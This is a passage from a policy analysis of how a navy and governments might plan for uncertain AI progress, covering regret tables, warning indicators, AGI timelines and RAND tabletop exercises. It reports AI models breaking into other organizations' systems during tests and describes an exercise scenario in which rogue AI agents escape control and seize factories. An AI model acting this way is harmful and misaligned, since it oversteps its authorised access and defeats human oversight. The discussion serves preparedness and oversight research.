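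A plan for a new warship might assume that the navy can buy advanced chips throughout the ship's life. A war over Taiwan could make that assumption false. Paying for a chip factory elsewhere would be a shaping action, and writing the ship's software so that it also runs on older chips would be a hedge. Planners can find hedges by imagining that the assumption has already failed and planning again from there. Some assumptions are beyond anyone's control. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of a quiet dinner outdoors. The host can't change the weather, so the only useful preparation is a hedge, such as a room to move into.

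There is little evidence on whether the method leads to better plans. Dewar and colleagues accepted that nobody could prove this in the short term, and judged the method a success because Army planners found it useful. That is a weak test, since people can like a method that doesn't help them. But the method takes little effort to try, and it can reveal an assumption that the builders of a computer model also made without noticing.

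### Averages, worst cases and regret

Planners who have tested several plans need a rule for choosing among them. In *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning*, Abbass, Bender and colleagues (2009) argued against averaging over the scenarios and against preparing for the worst one. They were working on how many field vehicles an army would need in 2025. In an invented example, three scenarios require 200, 300 and 1,000 vehicles. The average is 500, which is far too few in one scenario and too many in the other two. Buying 1,000 is safe but probably wasteful.

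Abbass and colleagues instead looked for good fleets for each scenario, tested every fleet in all the other scenarios, and grouped similar fleets to map paths from the present fleet to later ones. Their objection applies more strongly to averaging requirements than to averaging losses. The fleet with the lowest average loss may not be close to 500 vehicles, because having too few may be much worse than having some to spare.

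Regret is another way to compare plans. It measures how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future:

$$R_{ij} = L_{ij} - \min_k L_{kj}$$

A planner who uses this rule finds each plan's largest regret and chooses the plan for which it is smallest. The table applies the rule to three plans a navy might consider, using invented losses. "Buying options" means hiring technical staff, writing modular contracts that let the navy replace a ship's computers separately, and keeping a reserve of spare chips. The losses for that plan assume the navy uses its options once it can see which future it is in.

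| Plan | Loss if progress is fast | Loss if progress stays on trend | Loss if progress stalls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present programme | 100 | 40 | 5 | 80 |
| Rebuild the force around AI now | 20 | 30 | 70 | 65 |
| Buy options | 45 | 25 | 20 | 25 |

If progress is fast, rebuilding is the best plan, with a loss of 20. Keeping the present programme then has a regret of 80, and buying options has a regret of 25. If progress stalls, keeping the present programme is best, and rebuilding has a regret of 65. Buying options is the best plan only if progress stays on trend, but it is never more than 25 worse than the best plan, so it has the smallest maximum regret.

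A different rule can favor a different plan. A planner might count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below some limit. With a limit of 30, the options plan passes in all three futures and each of the other plans passes in two. With a limit of 10, the rebuilding plan passes in two futures and each of the others passes in one. So people who all want a robust plan can still disagree about which plan is robust, and they would do better to agree on the rule before they see the results.

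### When the odds change the answer

Regret ignores probabilities, but the planner can't ignore them entirely. Suppose that a stall has a 10 per cent chance and fast progress has a chance of $f$, which leaves $0.9 - f$ for the trend. The expected losses are

$$\text{rebuild: } 20f + 30(0.9-f) + 7 = 34 - 10f$$

$$\text{options: } 45f + 25(0.9-f) + 2 = 24.5 + 20f$$

The two expected losses are equal when $f$ is about 32 per cent. If fast progress is more likely than that, rebuilding has the lower expected loss. A planner who thinks fast progress has a 50 per cent chance, but buys options because they do better on regret, accepts an expected loss of 34.5 instead of 29.

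The threshold depends heavily on the chance of a stall. If that chance is $s$, rebuilding beats options when

$$f > \frac{1+9s}{6}$$

If the chance of a stall is 20 per cent, rebuilding has a lower expected loss than options only if the chance of fast progress is at least 47 per cent. If the chance of a stall is above one in three, rebuilding can't beat options. Keeping the present programme has the lowest expected loss only if a stall is more likely than not.

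Forecasters' estimates fall on both sides of the 32 per cent line. If fast progress means AI that is more competent than any human expert before 2029, Kokotajlo puts the odds above 50 per cent, which favours rebuilding, and Erdil puts them at about 20 per cent, which favours options. A navy that can't choose between them might average the two to 35 per cent, which makes the expected loss from rebuilding one unit lower than from options. Most planners would probably still choose options, accepting the extra unit to lower their worst possible loss from 70 to 45. That seems reasonable when the 35 per cent is an average of two guesses.

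The losses are guesses too. The 45 for options in the fast future assumes that the navy can use them in time. If modular contracts take six years to write and AI takes three years to arrive, the loss would be much closer to the 100 from doing nothing. If it is above 85, rebuilding also does better than options on regret. At 90, rebuilding has the lower expected loss once the chance of fast progress reaches about 13 per cent, again assuming a 10 per cent chance of a stall.

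### Whether to plan for the early arrival of AGI

Governments face the same choice when they decide how much to do now in case AGI arrives soon. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue for planning around the hardest outcomes. They say policymakers could have foreseen many of the trends behind the attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst those trends might lead to, and then had to scramble. They don't claim to know how AI will develop, but they want leaders to be ready to change their plans if a crisis comes this decade, or even within the current presidential term.

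Their examples are all crises that happened. A fair test would also include crises that governments feared but that never happened, and the cost of preparing for them.

People can also disagree about what the worst outcome is. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, agrees that the consequences of AGI would be serious enough to justify preparing now, whether it comes in a few years or never. But he warns against concentrating on any one danger. A crash programme might keep the United States ahead but push China into a race, while a moratorium might prevent AI from escaping human control but let China take the lead. People who assume the worst about China will want nearly opposite policies from those who assume the worst about the technology.

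Sarma and colleagues compare the consequences of preparing too late and too early. If AGI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and a better-organized rival might get ahead. If it comes in 2050, a government that started in the 2020s will have paid early for skilled people and ways of testing AI, which are useful anyway. This makes early preparation seem like an easy choice.

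But preparing too much also has downsides, and they are harder to see. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the argument from catastrophe, taken to extremes, could justify almost any amount of spending.

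Asking how much of the loss the spending would prevent puts a limit on that argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early AGI has a 5 per cent chance and would cost an unprepared country 1,000. Spending as much as 50 would be worthwhile only if it prevented the entire loss. If it would prevent a tenth, the limit is 5. People who warn of catastrophe tend to argue about the size of the loss and sceptics about its probability, but a programme's value depends just as much on whether it would work.

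Sceptics support some preparation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recommends reducing uncertainty and building resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control, because they expect such measures to do a lot of harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In the table's terms, they object to rebuilding the force but might well buy options.

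Sarma and colleagues also separate actions that help whenever AGI comes from those that make sense only for certain dates. They would base security policy on the shorter plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability is worse than building the means to test for it too soon. They would continue to support research regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can start later, but governments have to build the delivery system in advance, since improving unemployment insurance takes years of legislative and administrative work.

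They admit that many of these preparations wouldn't be ready in time if the shortest timelines are right, and treat that as a reason to hurry. But some projects would finish too late even if they were rushed. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, a navy could hire engineers and write contingency plans before then, but it couldn't design a ship. Someone who takes the early dates seriously should rank preparations partly by how soon they would be useful.

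### The Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a plan for the United States that is meant to work whatever course AI takes. They worry that governments will expect the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and will take dangerous risks to get there first or to stop a rival. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win or slow the race to AGI.

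The name "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would destroy their weapons before they could respond. By the late 1960s, their arsenals were much more likely to survive one, so leaders no longer had to decide everything in the first minutes of a crisis. RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast with Frelinger and Mueller, describes time as an asset and compares AI development to taking a boat down unmapped rapids. The government has limited control over the speed and can't see far ahead, so its main job is to keep the boat upright.

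Rideout should do fairly well in the table's three futures. If progress stalls, secure data centres and a reliable power supply are still useful. If a rival gets ahead, a country that expects to survive the rival's initial advantage has less reason to attack in a panic. The strategy also doesn't depend on predicting who will be first, which nobody can do well.

The strategy depends more on the pace of AI progress than it seems to. Frelinger and Mueller expect an uneven transition that could last much longer than some people imagine, which would leave time to build defences. If AI went from helping researchers to far surpassing them within months, most of those defences would come too late. The nuclear comparison also has limits. Engineers knew roughly what a nuclear weapon did, so they could estimate whether a missile silo or a submarine would survive an attack. Nobody can make that estimate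 for an AI weapon that doesn't exist yet. Nuclear crises also calmed down because both sides had arsenals that could survive, so one country following the strategy may not be enough.

RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) presents a related strategy that puts more emphasis on keeping options open. It compares seven approaches, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and finds that each depends on unsettled assumptions. Committing to one too early closes off the others, but waiting too long also closes off options. For example, a navy that waits for certainty may find that the shipyards are full and the engineers have taken other jobs.

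### Actions that help in every future

A no-regret action is worth taking in every future under consideration. The Strategist suggests finding candidates quickly by imagining that a wild card has happened and asking what you would regret not having done. An action that makes sense across several such scenarios is probably worth taking anyway.

Nearly every action would help in some future, so the planner also has to ask what it costs and whether its benefits would exceed that cost if AI progress stalled. The next table splits the "buy options" plan into its parts. For each part, it shows an invented cost and how much loss the action would prevent, compared with keeping the present programme.

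| Action | Cost | Loss prevented if progress is fast | Loss prevented on trend | Loss prevented in a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire technical staff | 5 | 25 | 12 | 7 |
| Write modular contracts | 12 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Keep a reserve of chips | 8 | 15 | 8 | 1 |

Only hiring staff passes the no-regret test. If AI progress stalls, the navy's own engineers could still maintain its ordinary software and stop it from buying AI systems that don't work. Modular contracts lose 10 in a stall and the reserve loses 7, so both are bets on AI continuing to improve. They may be very good bets, but calling them no-regret would mislead whoever has to pay for them.

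A plan made up only of no-regret actions can be a poor one, because it excludes any spending that might turn out to be wasted, even if that spending would reduce the losses from a shock. If the navy only hires the staff, it loses 80 in the fast future, the shock it fears most, compared with 45 if it buys all three options.

The value of the reserve depends on why progress stalls. If AI has reached a technical ceiling, chips remain easy to buy and the reserve is mostly a waste. If a war has stopped production in Taiwan, the reserve might prevent a loss of 30 instead of 1, which would easily justify its cost. A planner should therefore split the stall into at least two futures before rejecting the reserve. Stored chips also become outdated, so the cost should include the navy's continual replacement of them.

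The most common candidates for no-regret actions in the published proposals are expertise and resilience. Sarma and colleagues recommend technical expertise, the capacity to test AI systems, ways of tracking their progress, and forums for international coordination. RAND (2026) argues that the central goal of AI policy should be resilience, meaning the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and criticizes the present wait-and-see approach. These ideas seem sensible, but resilience is a goal rather than an action, and achieving it can be cheap or extremely expensive. Fixing known security holes in a navy's networks would probably count as a no-regret action, while building a duplicate of every data centre probably would not.

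The Strategist argues that actions worth taking in every future are neglected because short-term priorities with more visible results tend to win. That is often true, but an action may also be neglected because it has a drawback that its supporters have left out. For example, AI engineers can earn far more at a technology company, so a navy might have to break its own pay rules to hire them, or take them from other work that also matters. Before calling the hiring no-regret, the planner should find out what that other work was worth.

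## Warning signs and when to change the plan

A navy can postpone some actions until there is better evidence, as long as it decides in advance what evidence would be enough. This is called adaptive planning. Planners choose a first set of actions, write down the assumptions behind them, and pick indicators, which are observable signs of whether those assumptions still hold. They then set triggers, the indicator levels at which they will review or change the plan, and prepare a response to each so that nobody has to invent one in a crisis.

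London's flood defence plan is a good example of one that can change in response to warning signs. Britain's Environment Agency maintains the existing walls and barriers, tracks the sea level and other indicators, and reviews the plan regularly. It expects to decide by about 2040 how to upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier, so that the work is finished by about 2070. If the sea rises faster than expected, it can bring those dates forward. AI planners, however, may get only months of warning rather than the decades that flood planners get.

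The navy in the earlier examples might start by hiring technical staff and writing modular contracts. Keeping the ships' upgrade on its present schedule assumes that AI won't start improving much faster. One indicator for that assumption is the share of AI research done by AI. The trigger is that share reaching some set level, and the prepared response is to use the contract clause that lets the navy order the shipyard to finish early.

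### Matching indicators to shocks

The timings in this table are rough judgements about what somebody outside the AI companies would see.

| Indicator | Shock it could reveal | How soon it shows a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research automated | Automated research | Months, when a company publishes figures | Companies can count it in different ways |
| Length of tasks AI completes | Faster progress, or a technical ceiling | Weeks after a model's release; six months or more for a trend | Mostly covers software |
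| Capability indices | Faster progress, or a technical ceiling | Weeks after a release; six months or more for a trend | One unusually large training run can look like a faster trend |
| Chip deliveries | Loss of Taiwanese production | A month or two | Doesn't show how developers use the chips |
| Lending to data centres | Financing collapse | Days for bond prices, months for private loans | Lenders also get nervous for other reasons |
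| Legislation | Pause or crash programme | Months before most laws, but little warning of emergency orders | Most bills fail |
| Military movements | War over Taiwan | Weeks or months before an invasion, perhaps days before a blockade | Exercises can look like preparations |

Planners will often see a decelerator before it affects AI. TSMC publishes its revenue every month, so a halt in production would show up quickly, while developers might not run short of chips for some months. A fall in lending could come a year or more before compute stops growing. Measures of capability, however, show an accelerator only after it has started to work.

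Military movements are easy to see but hard to interpret. American officials warned about Russian forces near Ukraine for about three months before the invasion of February 2022. But Russia had also massed troops there in spring 2021 and withdrawn many of them. A planner who treated that earlier build-up as a trigger would have acted on a false alarm. China regularly holds large exercises around Taiwan, and a blockade could begin as one of them.

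Planners need to check capability measures more than once a year. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they updated their international safety report nine months after it came out. Between January and August 2025, the length of software tasks that the best AI could complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours. A ministry that checked only each January would not have seen this threefold increase until January 2026.

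Sarma and colleagues consider AI's effect on AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose ways to measure this effect in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). Some measures are fairly easy for a company to record, such as its number of researchers, how it divides its compute, and the share of its research budget spent on equipment instead of people. Randomized trials that compare people with AI take much more work. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together because none is reliable alone.

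Staff surveys are easy to run but provide weak evidence. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that the company's survey provided little information about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

### How far a signal should change the odds

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an accelerator has already begun (the numbers here are invented). An indicator gives a signal 70 per cent of the time if the accelerator has begun and 20 per cent of the time if it hasn't. In 100 such cases, the accelerator has begun in 20, and the signal appears in 14 of them. It also appears in 16 of the other 80. So 14 of the 30 signals are correct, and seeing one raises the chance that the accelerator has begun from 20 to 47 per cent.

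With several signals, it is quicker to use odds. If $A$ means that the accelerator has begun and $S$ is the signal,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(S \mid \text{not } A)}$$

The planner starts with odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, and each signal multiplies them by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. One signal raises the odds to 0.875, the same 47 per cent probability as before. Two independent signals raise them to 3.06, a probability of 75 per cent.

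The absence of a signal is also evidence. It multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, so if one indicator gives no signal, the chance falls from 20 per cent to about 9. If one indicator gives a signal and another does not, the chance is 24.7 per cent, a little above the original 20.

Two signals count as independent only if they would go wrong for different reasons. If the second indicator is another index that uses the same test scores and always rises with the first, it is certain to rise once the planner has seen the first signal, whether or not the accelerator has begun. It therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the chance that the accelerator has begun stays at 47 per cent.

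Indicators often overlap only partly. Suppose that after the first signal, the second appears 90 per cent of the time if the accelerator has begun and 80 per cent of the time if it hasn't. Seeing the second signal then multiplies the odds that the accelerator has begun by only 1.125, which raises the chance from 47 to 50 per cent. A planner who treated the two signals as independent would raise it to 75 per cent.

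The evidence that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled has this problem. METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and sets of benchmarks, and nearly every version gave about the same result. But Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the philosopher Toby Ord questioned something that most of these versions share. One model, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. The repeated analyses do little to address this objection. METR's other evidence might, since it doesn't all come from test scores, but Anthropic removed most of it from the public version.

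### How likely is likely enough to act

Suppose that acting costs 10. If the accelerator has begun, acting averts a loss of 40, and if it hasn't, acting achieves nothing. When the chance that it has begun is $p$, the expected benefit is $40p$, so acting is worthwhile if

$$40p > 10, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{10}{40} = 25\%$$

In general, a planner should act when the probability of the shock reaches the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert. In this example, the planner should wait at 20 per cent and act after one signal raises the probability to 47 per cent.

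An action is worth taking when the probability of the shock exceeds the action's cost divided by the loss it would avert. For an action that costs 2 and averts a loss of 20, that threshold is 10 per cent, so the planner should take it now, as part of the first set. For one that costs 30 and averts a loss of 50, the threshold is 60 per cent, so the planner should wait for two independent signals.

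In this example, waiting for a second signal before taking the action that costs 10 hardly helps. Acting after one signal has an expected gain of 0.467 × 40 − 10, or about 8.7. Waiting for the second indicator has about the same expected gain if acting later would still avert the full loss of 40. A second signal would only confirm the decision to act, and a quiet indicator would lower the probability to 24.7 per cent, where acting and not acting are almost equally good. If acting later would avert a loss of only 25, the expected gain from waiting falls to 3.8. Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision and the expected benefit of that change exceeds the expected loss from delay.

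Checking an indicator more often produces more false alarms. If it has a 20 per cent chance of a false signal each quarter, and the quarters are independent, the chance of at least one false signal in a year is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59 per cent. A planner who acts on the first signal without considering the quiet quarters before it will often respond to a false alarm. Quiet quarters should lower the estimated probability that the accelerator has begun, though older ones count for less because it could have begun since.

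### The dispute over trip wires

In the summary of their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise any assumption that AGI is far off if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 per cent of AI research. But in a later chapter they warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They point out that policy didn't change dramatically after AI passed professional exams, reached the top of benchmarks meant to last for years, or gained a huge number of users.

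The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger only starts a review. But Sarma and colleagues go further in the later chapter, advising against setting thresholds for automatic responses or committing to specific responses in advance. Their examples only weakly support this. Governments generally hadn't promised to act when AI passed a bar exam, so their inaction doesn't show that such a promise would have failed. It may show only that officials tend to let milestones pass when nobody has agreed beforehand how to respond.

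Their point that thresholds are hard to specify is stronger. A trigger based on the length of software projects also has to specify a success rate. Chan and colleagues cite a model that could complete tasks of 1 hour and 10 minutes 80 per cent of the time, when the best models could complete tasks of several hours about half the time.

The trigger of 50 per cent of AI research being "substantially automated" has a similar problem. Rodriguez reports that Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish early in 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, with people supervising. That is below 50 per cent, but "substantially automated" is a looser standard than "from start to finish", so on some readings AI may already have passed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

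A precise threshold can be awkward to apply. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. In August the company reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of that report. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

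METR staff concluded in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compares two documents that Anthropic produced a few days later. On 9 November, the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

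The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic could have avoided some of this confusion by stating the threshold as a probability, such as a 25 per cent chance that the pace has doubled, and by saying whether expected models count. Given METR's central estimate of about 2, Anthropic would have crossed that threshold by October at the latest.

Crossing the threshold has had a less obvious effect on what Anthropic does. Rodriguez says the company had planned to have much stronger protection against theft, and close monitoring of its own AI development, by the time it reached this point. When it announced that it had crossed the threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications. Three weeks later it delayed its next model's training to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff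 to safety* that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, but it isn't clear how much the threshold contributed to it. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic also publishes figures on productivity and AI's role in development, but hasn't proposed levels at which they would lead to limits.

A reasonable compromise is to make the review automatic, with a deadline and a named person in charge, but to let only cheap and reversible responses start without further approval. For example, a trigger could release money for a contract option but not cancel a ship, because no indicator in the table is reliable enough to justify that by itself.

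Planners also have to keep their starting point up to date. Sarma and colleagues' column on current AI abilities describes early 2026, and parts of it are already wrong. They wrote that models had broad knowledge of sensitive subjects but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone. A list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* shows that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have since broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

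The same column puts AI well below experts on the most novel reasoning problems. Rodriguez notes that by November, AI was helping to solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The entry on AI research has stayed more accurate. People still direct the research at Anthropic, although AI now does much more of it.

### What outsiders can't see

A shock may begin inside an AI company months before anyone outside has evidence of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. The public learned about them from METR on 5 November. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models made that argument much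 harder to defend.

If the July models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold, outsiders found out nearly four months late. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time.

The companies can be late to notice or disclose what their models have done. KTVU's list includes three organizations that Claude hacked. Anthropic discovered those hacks by going back through 141,000 test runs. Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

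If companies keep their best models private, a planner can learn very little from a lack of public signals. In the invented example, suppose secrecy cuts the chance of seeing the signal after an accelerator has begun from 70 per cent to 30. Seeing no signal then lowers the estimated chance that an accelerator has begun from 20 per cent to 18, rather than to 9. Seeing a signal raises it only to 27 per cent, which is still just enough to act on, but the planner will see one much less often.

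### Proposals for better access

Several proposals would give governments more information about AI development. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, suggested that the US government regularly interview staff at AI companies, run a hotline with trained specialists, and place auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In one of their scenarios, worried employees see a danger but don't know whom to tell. In a 2025 comment on US policy, METR proposed measuring how far the leading developers had automated their research and preparing to require reports of large training runs.

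Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps with figures combined across the industry. They suggest starting with how companies divide their compute, how much they spend on equipment, how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) sets out options from a forum of about 80 officials and experts. One is a government hub, modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center, that would combine reports from different agencies. Without one, a warning could reach a technology regulator but not the navy.

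Evaluators inside the companies would probably help the most, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also supports having them. They can ask new questions as they learn more, whereas a standard form covers only what its designers thought to ask about. Evaluators also need to be able to pass on what they find. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes an earlier exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, but each company could approve which private evidence METR published.

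Anthropic's worry about helping others go faster applies much less to a confidential report to a government, provided the government can keep it secret. Reporting can also distort the figures, which is a bigger problem. If a high share of automated research would bring restrictions, a company could lower its share on paper by having a person approve every experiment.

Domestic reporting also reveals nothing about a rival country's laboratories. A navy would have to rely on intelligence gathering and on rough rules for those, such as Amodei's estimate, reported by Mathur, that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. Such a rule would fail if a rival suddenly sped up in secret, which is the case the navy fears most.

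### How much warning a defence ministry needs

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. In the running example, AI is 6 years from some threshold at normal speed. Suppose an accelerator doubles the speed one year from now. The remaining 5 years of normal progress would then take 30 months. If outsiders take 6 months to recognize the change and the ministry takes 9 months to approve a response, the ministry has 15 months left to carry it out. That may be enough to train staff or change software, but not to build a ship.

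After the 6 months needed to recognize the change, ordinary budgeting could use up the rest of the 30 months. The US defence department usually starts preparing a budget about two years before it can spend the money.

A ministry may therefore save more time by deciding faster than by recognizing a change sooner. If better access to the companies cut the time to recognize a change from 6 months to 2, it would save 4 months. If approving the response and setting money aside beforehand cut the decision from 9 months to 1, that would save 8. The ministry also controls its own procedures, whereas access depends on the companies and on new laws.

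For projects with very long lead times, no indicator in the table gives enough warning. A navy that waits for a signal before designing a different ship will get the ship years too late, so the original design has to include spare power, cooling and space for computers that nobody has built yet.

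## What exercises with officials show

Even a timely warning is of little use if officials can't agree on what it means. Readers of a written scenario tend to miss this problem, because the author knows whether a power cut is an accident or an attack and soon tells them. In an exercise, people have to choose a response before anyone tells them which it is.

Acting out the roles may also better show what people would do. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes research on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both forecast badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's place. Groups that took on the roles and interacted came much closer to the actual decisions. This is evidence that role play can help predict how people respond to an event, but not whether the event will happen.

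Exercises differ mainly in how the players' decisions affect what happens next. In a discussion exercise, players talk through a prepared crisis, and the story continues the same way whatever they decide. In a seminar game, a facilitator judges the results of their decisions and describes the new situation. A game with rules and chance uses scores and dice for at least some of those judgements. Organizers use these names loosely, and RAND calls the same sessions both exercises and games.

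### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's sessions are discussion exercises under this definition. They adapt a format called "The Day After". RAND researchers had used it to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on information systems in the 1990s, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. In the AGI version, ten to sixteen people meet for two hours. They usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. After a briefing on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, they discuss options from their fictional staff and recommend a response. The crisis then develops, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

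The reports on these sessions share the main title *Infinite Potential*. The one by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) covers six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants first learned from intelligence reports that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for direct government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it said represented AGI.

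Participants often recommended investing capital in AI companies and relaxing energy rules, and suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. But they disagreed about the larger aim. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Jim Mitre described the same split when he warned against planning for only one danger.

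Both groups lacked a way to check the technical claims their advice depended on. This gap seems to exist outside the exercises too. In 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and still found it hard to tell whether the company had passed its own threshold. A committee that had a few hours and only the company's word to rely on would do worse.

The "Robot Insurgency" scenario focuses more on identifying the event. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories,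 for unknown reasons.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilize to pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought it would be very hard to do both. They could agree on some actions that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Because they were unsure whether more attacks would follow, they leaned towards more aggressive measures.

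In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They found they had no good way to shut down selected machines, no detailed list of the infrastructure most at risk, and no prepared plan. Every group wanted a private channel to China for such an emergency. In the two sessions that discussed the public's role, some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

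Of the 50 participants in the four sessions, 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the 17 officials were in the last session, which had no analysts. The results therefore largely reflect how analysts think officials should respond.

RAND has since run many more sessions. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions, with 119 participants, about a virus designed with AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "Societal Warfare" covers seven sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026. Their players included former federal officials.

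*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the best sessions for learning about serving officials. In each of Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

| Scenario | Crisis | Sessions | What participants lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China starts a crash programme, then a US company says it has AGI | 6 | A way to check technical claims quickly |
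| Robot Insurgency | An unexplained cyberattack turns out to be the work of rogue AI | 4 | Fast attribution, selective shutdowns and a response plan |
| Viral Uplift | An AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups seek similar weapons | 10 | Better biological surveillance and early warning |
| Societal Warfare | China exploits American anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure | 7 | Fast attribution and links between federal and state officials |
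| European cyber crisis | Criminals misuse a government-backed model, then a rival releases an equally capable one that anyone can download | 3 | An agreed threshold for a national crisis and independent testing of models |

The European officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They concluded that governments should agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Even a threshold that only settled whether the cabinet should meet would have saved them time without committing them to anything.

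### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Britain and the United States have developed since 2017, players' decisions affect what happens next, whereas the first decision RAND's participants make can't change their second turn. Normally, two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research capacity among projects. Teams can keep their choices secret, and the facilitator works out all the results together.

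Research follows a technology tree, a chart in which each advance makes later ones available. The 2019 version had many branches, while a later version has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. AGI is at the top, along with a set of AI services that could together transform society just as much.

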